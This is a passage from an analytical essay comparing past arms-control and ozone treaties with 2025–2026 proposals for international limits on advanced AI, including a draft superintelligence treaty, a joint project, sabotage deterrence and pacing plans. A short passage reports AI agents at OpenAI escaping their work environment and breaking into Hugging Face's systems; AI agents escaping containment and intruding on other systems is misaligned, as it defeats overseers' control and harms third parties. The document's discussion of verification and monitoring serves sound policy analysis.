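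| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or storing germ weapons | No inspectors | The Security Council, subject to veto | The Soviet Union secretly built the largest programme in history |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Making, storing or using chemical weapons | Inspectors visit declared sites and factories | Members can suspend rights, or refer a case to the Security Council | Members destroyed all declared stocks, but Syria hid some and used them |
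| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports and air measurements | Members restrict trade with outsiders | Countries ended about 99% of controlled production and use |

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any, in return for help with peaceful nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa's foreign minister told reporters in 2026 that his country is the only one to have developed nuclear weapons and then destroyed them (Africanews, *South Africa says global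 tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, 2026).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably deserves only part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries such as West Germany and Japan also had American protection, and the United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea to abandon weapons programmes. Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's pursuit of a bomb at undeclared sites, which came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up stronger rules that give inspectors access to more places, but countries may choose whether to accept them.

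The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a government may ignore a ban if it expects nobody to check. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that took formal charge of the treaty, but at about the same time it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

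Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the biological weapons treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. Soviet leaders had worried about the same trade-off between inspection and secrecy in 1946. Germs are also harder to count than warheads, because a laboratory can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and grow a new one later.

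The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest inspectorate of the three arms treaties. By July 2023 its members had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept some hidden. In April 2017 Syrian forces killed more than 80 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. After international investigators blamed Syria, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in the Security Council. The United States bombed a Syrian air base, and the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but neither made Syria give up its hidden stocks. Inspectors gained much better access only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

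### Why the ozone agreement worked

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but later amendments required them to stop almost completely.

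A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to regulate. The largest, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter of the total and decided in 1988 to stop. Substitutes were fairly cheap, and some electronics factories found they could clean circuit boards with water instead.

The United States also had good reason to act alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that cutting CFCs would cost the country about 21 billion dollars by 2075 and bring benefits of about 1.4 trillion dollars, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, even if no other country joined. Unlike a state in the arms game, the United States, the most important participant, stood to gain from restraint whatever the others did.

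Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol and might have stayed out. It gave them ten extra years to phase out CFCs, and from 1991 a fund paid to convert their factories. Members also had to stop trading in CFCs with countries outside the agreement. Suppose using CFCs is worth 5 to a country, and staying out loses it 0.1 in trade for every member. With 40 members it loses 4 and stays out, but with 60 it loses 6 and joins. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join. The protocol came into force only once countries responsible for two-thirds of CFC use had ratified it, so the trade penalty mattered from the start. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

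Large emissions are hard to hide because they mix into air that everyone can sample. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

The large cuts in nuclear weapons came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, not from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two superpowers had about 70,000 warheads at their peak in 1986. The nine nuclear-armed states had a total of 12,241 in January 2025, about 90% of them American or Russian, according to the Stockholm institute's figures in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

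The last of these agreements, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. No binding limits now apply to the two largest arsenals, for the first time in more than half a century. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 over American support for Ukraine (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Russia offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Trump did not commit to doing so.

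The main disagreement over new nuclear arms talks is about who should take part. The United States wants to include China, which experts expect to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. Russia says that if China is included, Britain and France should be too (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026). China refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is so much smaller (Africanews, *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires*, 2026).

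A balance is harder to define when more countries take part. Suppose the United States insisted on having at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on having at least as many as the United States, Britain and France combined. Both demands could be met only if China, Britain and France had no warheads.

The US and Russia agreed in February to begin new arms control talks quickly. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that the talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented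 summit*).

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also under strain. At their review conference in April and May 2026, its members failed to agree on a final document, as they had in 2015 and 2022. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The conference's president called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (WTOP News, 2026). The treaty remains in force, with 191 parties.

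A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons altogether, and 75 countries have ratified it. They held their first review conference in the week ending 4 December, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The ban's supporters hope it will make the weapons less respectable, but so far it binds only countries that do not have them.

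### Which features predict success?

Control seems to work best when a technology has few producers, states lose little by giving it up, outsiders can detect violations, and punishing violators does little harm to the punishers. The Montreal Protocol met all four conditions, while the Baruch Plan would have required a state to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. Research on treaties in general also suggests that enforcement makes them more effective.

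The evidence for this list is thin. Four features, each present or absent, make 16 possible combinations, and these five cases cover at most five of them. They can't show whether trade penalties mattered more than cheap substitutes, because the ozone agreement had both. The cases are not a random sample either, since governments mostly sign treaties they expect to find acceptable.

How useful a weapon is may also matter more than how well it is inspected. Most countries appear to have obeyed the Biological Weapons Convention without any inspectors, probably because germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the attacker's own troops. If a new technology made germ weapons precise, the treaty might fail quickly. Nuclear weapons are much more useful to a frightened government, which helps explain why their owners accept limits but not abolition.

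None of these agreements has had to deal with the danger that worries Bostrom most, an easy way for individuals to kill large numbers of people. The closest case was the 1995 attack by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that made sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until the following month. The Chemical Weapons Convention now requires its members to have such laws, and since 2004 the Security Council has required every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from private groups. But each government still does its own policing, and some can barely police their own capitals.

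## Would the agreements proposed for AI end the race?

Governments could control the chemicals that damage the ozone layer partly because few companies made them. Even fewer companies make the chips that advanced AI needs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. But governments expect to lose far more by holding back on AI than they lost by giving up those chemicals. According to War on the Rocks (2026), Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI wins."

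A country that pauses AI development alone achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together and nobody stopped other developers, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The proposals differ mainly in how they would hold everyone else back.

### A treaty against superintelligence

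The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping.

Members would promise not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on their territory from building it. Because nobody knows which step would be the last before superintelligence, members would also give up work that brings it materially closer. The draft limits how many arithmetic operations a computer may carry out in training, the process of adjusting a model until it performs well.

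| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to improve a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the proposed ceiling is below what companies were already using in 2025. They could keep running their existing models.

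To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The draft therefore lets anyone keep up to 16 such chips, but owners of larger groups would have to place them in declared facilities within 120 days. Inspectors there would use cameras, measure electricity use and repeat some of the declared work to check the results. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If nobody could verify what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

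Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would have to help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building superintelligence. Normally they would start with sanctions, but any member with credible evidence of a violation could then launch cyberattacks, seize chips or carry out air strikes on data centres. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, and it could not annex territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

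Scher and colleagues modelled much of their proposed agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would get access to chips in return for accepting inspections, just as members of that treaty get help with nuclear power. But the treaty's nuclear-armed members promise only not to help other countries get the bomb. Scher and colleagues wanted a stronger duty because they consider a single superintelligence about as dangerous as a full nuclear war. The world has lived with nuclear weapons in four countries outside the treaty, but Scher and colleagues think even one exception to an AI agreement would be too dangerous.

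A member could attack to punish a violation without waiting for the Security Council, and an Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. The United States and China would be the Executive Council's first members. Each could veto its decisions, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone else.

The veto weakens the treaty's checks on the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. Members could carry out up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in any one country, but the council would have to approve each one unanimously, so either country could block inspections on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their own spies and satellites as well. If one caught the other cheating, it would have to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power.

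### Checking what researchers do

Limiting computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. The draft therefore also bans research on better general training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help governments check whether others obey such a ban.

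Some of the proposals apply to known companies. Software could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would not see the company's other secrets. Inspectors could work full-time inside companies, as they have in every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also wants inspectors to look for unfamiliar methods in any large training run. A secret team might invent a better method on a few hidden chips, but to make full use of it the team would probably want a large, monitored data centre, where inspectors could notice the method.

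Scher hopes mainly that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies will expose secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. A similar scheme for AI could also offer asylum to informants and their families. If each person on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, a project with 150 people would have about a 78% chance of being reported that year, and one with ten people about a 10% chance. Secret projects usually try to recruit loyal people, so the real figures might be lower.

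Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban, and admits several gaps. About half of the advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method could find every group of chips that small. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers also have to test them at a larger scale, where inspectors have another chance to catch them. Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Lie detectors are unreliable, and nobody can yet prove that a model cannot do AI research. A government could also use the verification tools to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate science.

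### Building it together

Governments could instead develop advanced AI through a single consortium and enforce a moratorium on its development everywhere else, as Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023). Others have suggested a looser version modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together.

Members would give up their national AI projects in return for a share in a joint one, so they would have less reason to race. Inspectors would also have an easier job, because any large training run outside the joint project would be a violation in itself. The American plan of 1946 would have made uranium easier to inspect in the same way.

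The members of a joint AI project would still have to divide control. When countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, the United States began with about 61% of the shares, which reflected its technical lead. China would be unlikely to accept a US share that large in a project that might decide the balance of power. A trained model is also a computer file, so a member that left could take a copy, and the country that hosted the data centres could seize them. The members could reduce both dangers by dividing the digital keys to the strongest model, so that nobody could run it unless, say, seven of ten governments agreed.

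Scher and colleagues reject a joint project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence share human values. However, they list a globally monitored project as one of the possible conditions for eventually lifting their ban.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments may already be deterring each other without a treaty. They think a state would sabotage a rival's project if it expected the rival to gain superintelligence and dominate it. Each state, knowing this, has a reason not to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could begin with spying and secret interference in training, then escalate to cyberattacks on power supplies and finally to bombing data centres.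 To reduce the risk of war, they want governments to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic.

Nuclear deterrence works because a state can still strike back after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival finishes its project, so it depends on early warning. Suppose a state that races gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 3 if it is sabotaged, while holding back is worth 0. If the other side has an 80% chance of noticing the project and an 80% chance of then stopping it, the project fails 64% of the time. Racing is worth 0.36 × 10 minus 0.64 × 3, or about 1.7, so the state races. If both chances are 90%, the project fails 81% of the time and racing is worth about −0.5. The threat of sabotage therefore has to be very reliable to deter racing.

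Very large data centres are hard to hide, which favours deterrence. But a bombed developer may have a copy of its model elsewhere, and a project that relied on better methods instead of more chips would give less warning. The precedents for sabotage are the cyberattacks and air strikes that damaged Iran's nuclear plants, but Iran was a much weaker target than China or the United States, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons. After the strikes of 2025, Iran also shut inspectors out of the bombed sites, so sabotage can also end inspections.

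The draft treaty depends on a similar threat. But its members would agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, so an ordinary data centre would be less likely to provoke an attack.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

Staff at the leading AI companies made a more modest request in an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reported that 1,224 employees had signed it. Willison later counted 1,324, including OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

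The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) noted that they did not ask for a pause, and Fortune (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

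That summer, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the environment they were supposed to work in and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its development. In September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

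The incident was one of two reasons that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave for slowing down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety research. He proposed three steps, which they need not take strictly in order:

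1. Companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, so that outsiders can check whether they keep their promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of verifying it.

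Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. On 30 November he followed this with an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements, including risk assessments before training, a government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build a stronger one. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

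Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and according to a Fudan University summary, Amodei proposed in an earlier essay that the United States and its allies share their AI supply chains and tighten chip controls. So the plan would slow the race while trying to keep one side ahead. If the American lead is six months, two waits of 90 days would use it up unless Chinese companies waited too. China has little reason to accept a slower race that leaves it permanently behind.

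| Proposal | Who gives up what | Who checks | Who punishes | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty against superintelligence | Every member gives up large training runs and research on better methods | Inspectors, and American and Chinese intelligence | Any member, with a later review by the council | The United States and China |
| Joint project | Members give up their national projects | The members together | The members together | Whoever controls the project |
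| Threatened sabotage | Nobody gives up anything by agreement | Intelligence agencies | Each state for itself | The states best able to attack and hide |
| Amodei's plan | Companies give up some speed and secrecy | Evaluators inside companies | National governments | The companies and countries already ahead |

### What governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the White House in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. It is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. The arrangement resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban crisis. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly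 started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, so a quick way to ask questions could be valuable. But the agreement does not limit AI development or provide for verification or enforcement.

Some Americans wanted more. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss a slowdown. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said before the next summit that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

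Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Chinese state media reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two governments still disagreed over chips. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

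Neither the United States nor China wants binding limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and he has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Chinese officials say they favour global rules but object to exclusion. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and he proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain signed a non-binding declaration on military AI, but the United States and China declined. According to War on the Rocks, great powers are reluctant to accept limits while they are so unsure how much military advantage AI will bring.

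### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has started by sharing knowledge about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits every year. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for governments, companies and researchers, with the first in Geneva in July 2026 and the second in New York in 2027. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, having told the Security Council in 2025 that it rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

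The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian uses, and neither can inspect a company or order it to stop. A respected panel could still make an agreement easier by narrowing the disagreement about how dangerous AI is, as evidence on the ozone layer helped governments agree about CFCs. The Toda Peace Institute wants the General Assembly to start a process on verifying limits for the most advanced AI. It also wants a body with wider support than a coalition of democracies to have the power to restrict dangerous systems. Such a body would answer the complaint that two powers would run the draft treaty, but the countries with the most chips would have to accept a body they did not control.

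### When training needs fewer chips

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁴ after about four years, and would fit under the treaty's ceiling. After five years, sixteen H100 chips could train a model in three days that would now take them two years. A single invention can also bring several years' progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

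Scher guesses that a ban would cut research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take much longer.

| Research that continues | Years until a 10²⁶ model fits under the 10²⁴ ceiling |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4 |
| 10% | 42 |
| 1% | 419 |

The real delay would probably be shorter, because a few gifted people can account for much of the progress in a field. AI that can do research is a greater threat to the ban. A government that hid a capable model could run many copies of it instead of recruiting 150 people who might talk. Scher expects that once AI can do such research well, a violator will need only chips.

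The treaty may therefore be harder to enforce now than when Scher and colleagues wrote it. In August 2025, they judged that existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, Amodei believed that AI was progressing faster mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. Inspectors would now also have to check what models do after training, which is more intrusive. Scher and colleagues had warned that delay would make these checks necessary, which they see as a reason to act sooner.

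### Hidden data centres

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. A hidden group of 1,000 chips could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, but they deliberately set that ceiling well below the level they consider dangerous. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips more than three years, unless someone found a better method in the meantime.

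The inspectors' task therefore depends heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify. If the chips were destroyed instead, a violator might need a decade or more to build new factories, but everyone would lose the benefits of existing AI. Scher and colleagues preferred to keep the chips and accept a shorter warning.

### Companies that would have to slow down

Private firms lead AI development, whereas governments ran the nuclear weapons programmes. Under the draft treaty, each government would answer for the companies on its territory. Governments have done this before, as when the United States passed a law in 1998 to make its chemical companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. A large company is probably easier to supervise than a secret government laboratory, since it has offices and customers, and its employees would prefer not to break the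 law.

Firms would find it harder to agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on how to reduce the antitrust risk of such agreements.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes the dangers worse but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company benefits if a slowdown keeps its rivals behind. Amodei's later outline partly answers this objection because it would let a government block models, including Anthropic's.

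Amodei hopes that a careful company at the front will push the others to be careful too, but the blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that such a company also pushes them to go faster. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to replace voluntary restraint with a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban in one country would not bind the others, which is why the treaty's supporters insist on a worldwide agreement.

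### Who would watch the supervisors?

A body strong enough to stop every secret project could become very powerful. The draft treaty would allow chips to contain devices that let the Executive Council switch the chips off if it could not verify how their owners were using them. If hospitals, banks and armies came to depend on AI, the United States and China together could threaten any other country with a shutdown. Smaller countries could complain at a conference every three years but would have no vote on the rules.

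Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse the system, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, whereas under the treaty nobody would have it. The council would also lack an army, and each of its two members, the United States and China, could veto an abuse by the other. But the veto would protect other countries only while the two disagreed. Adding members such as India and the European Union would make collusion harder, and would also make it easier to block a justified inspection.

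A joint project is riskier than the treaty because it would create the decisive power that the treaty forbids. Anyone who captured the treaty's council could cut off the supply of chips, but whoever captured the project might control superintelligence, with no rival able to resist. Relying on threats of sabotage would avoid the need for a central body, but the strongest states would decide for themselves when an attack is justified.

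### Would the race move elsewhere?

Limits on one weapon have often pushed competition into another. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for numerical limits. It made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships and stopped an expensive race in battleships, but they soon began competing in heavy cruisers, which the treaty had limited in size but not in number. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers and then fitted more warheads to each missile.

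A ban on superintelligence would leave even more room for competition. Under the draft, members could still develop specialised AI for medicine, robots and industry, and run existing models in as many monitored data centres as they liked. Military data centres would face lighter checks so that their secrets stayed protected. States could still race to build better drones or more chips, and fear of falling behind would influence their budgets.

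But the ban might still make that competition less dangerous. In the example used for Fearon's model, the declining state attacked because its rival's chance of winning a war was about to jump from 0.3 to 0.7. If the chance had been about to rise only to 0.33, peace would have been worth up to 6.1 to the declining state and war only 6, so it would have kept the peace. Superintelligence could cause the kind of sudden jump that makes war attractive. Competition in drones or factories usually shifts power more slowly, which gives rivals time to respond.

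Continued rivalry between states would keep putting the ban at risk. A state that was losing an ordinary war, or expected to lose one, might decide that it had little to fear from sanctions and much to gain from secretly trying to build superintelligence. Its enemies would know this and might start their own projects as insurance.
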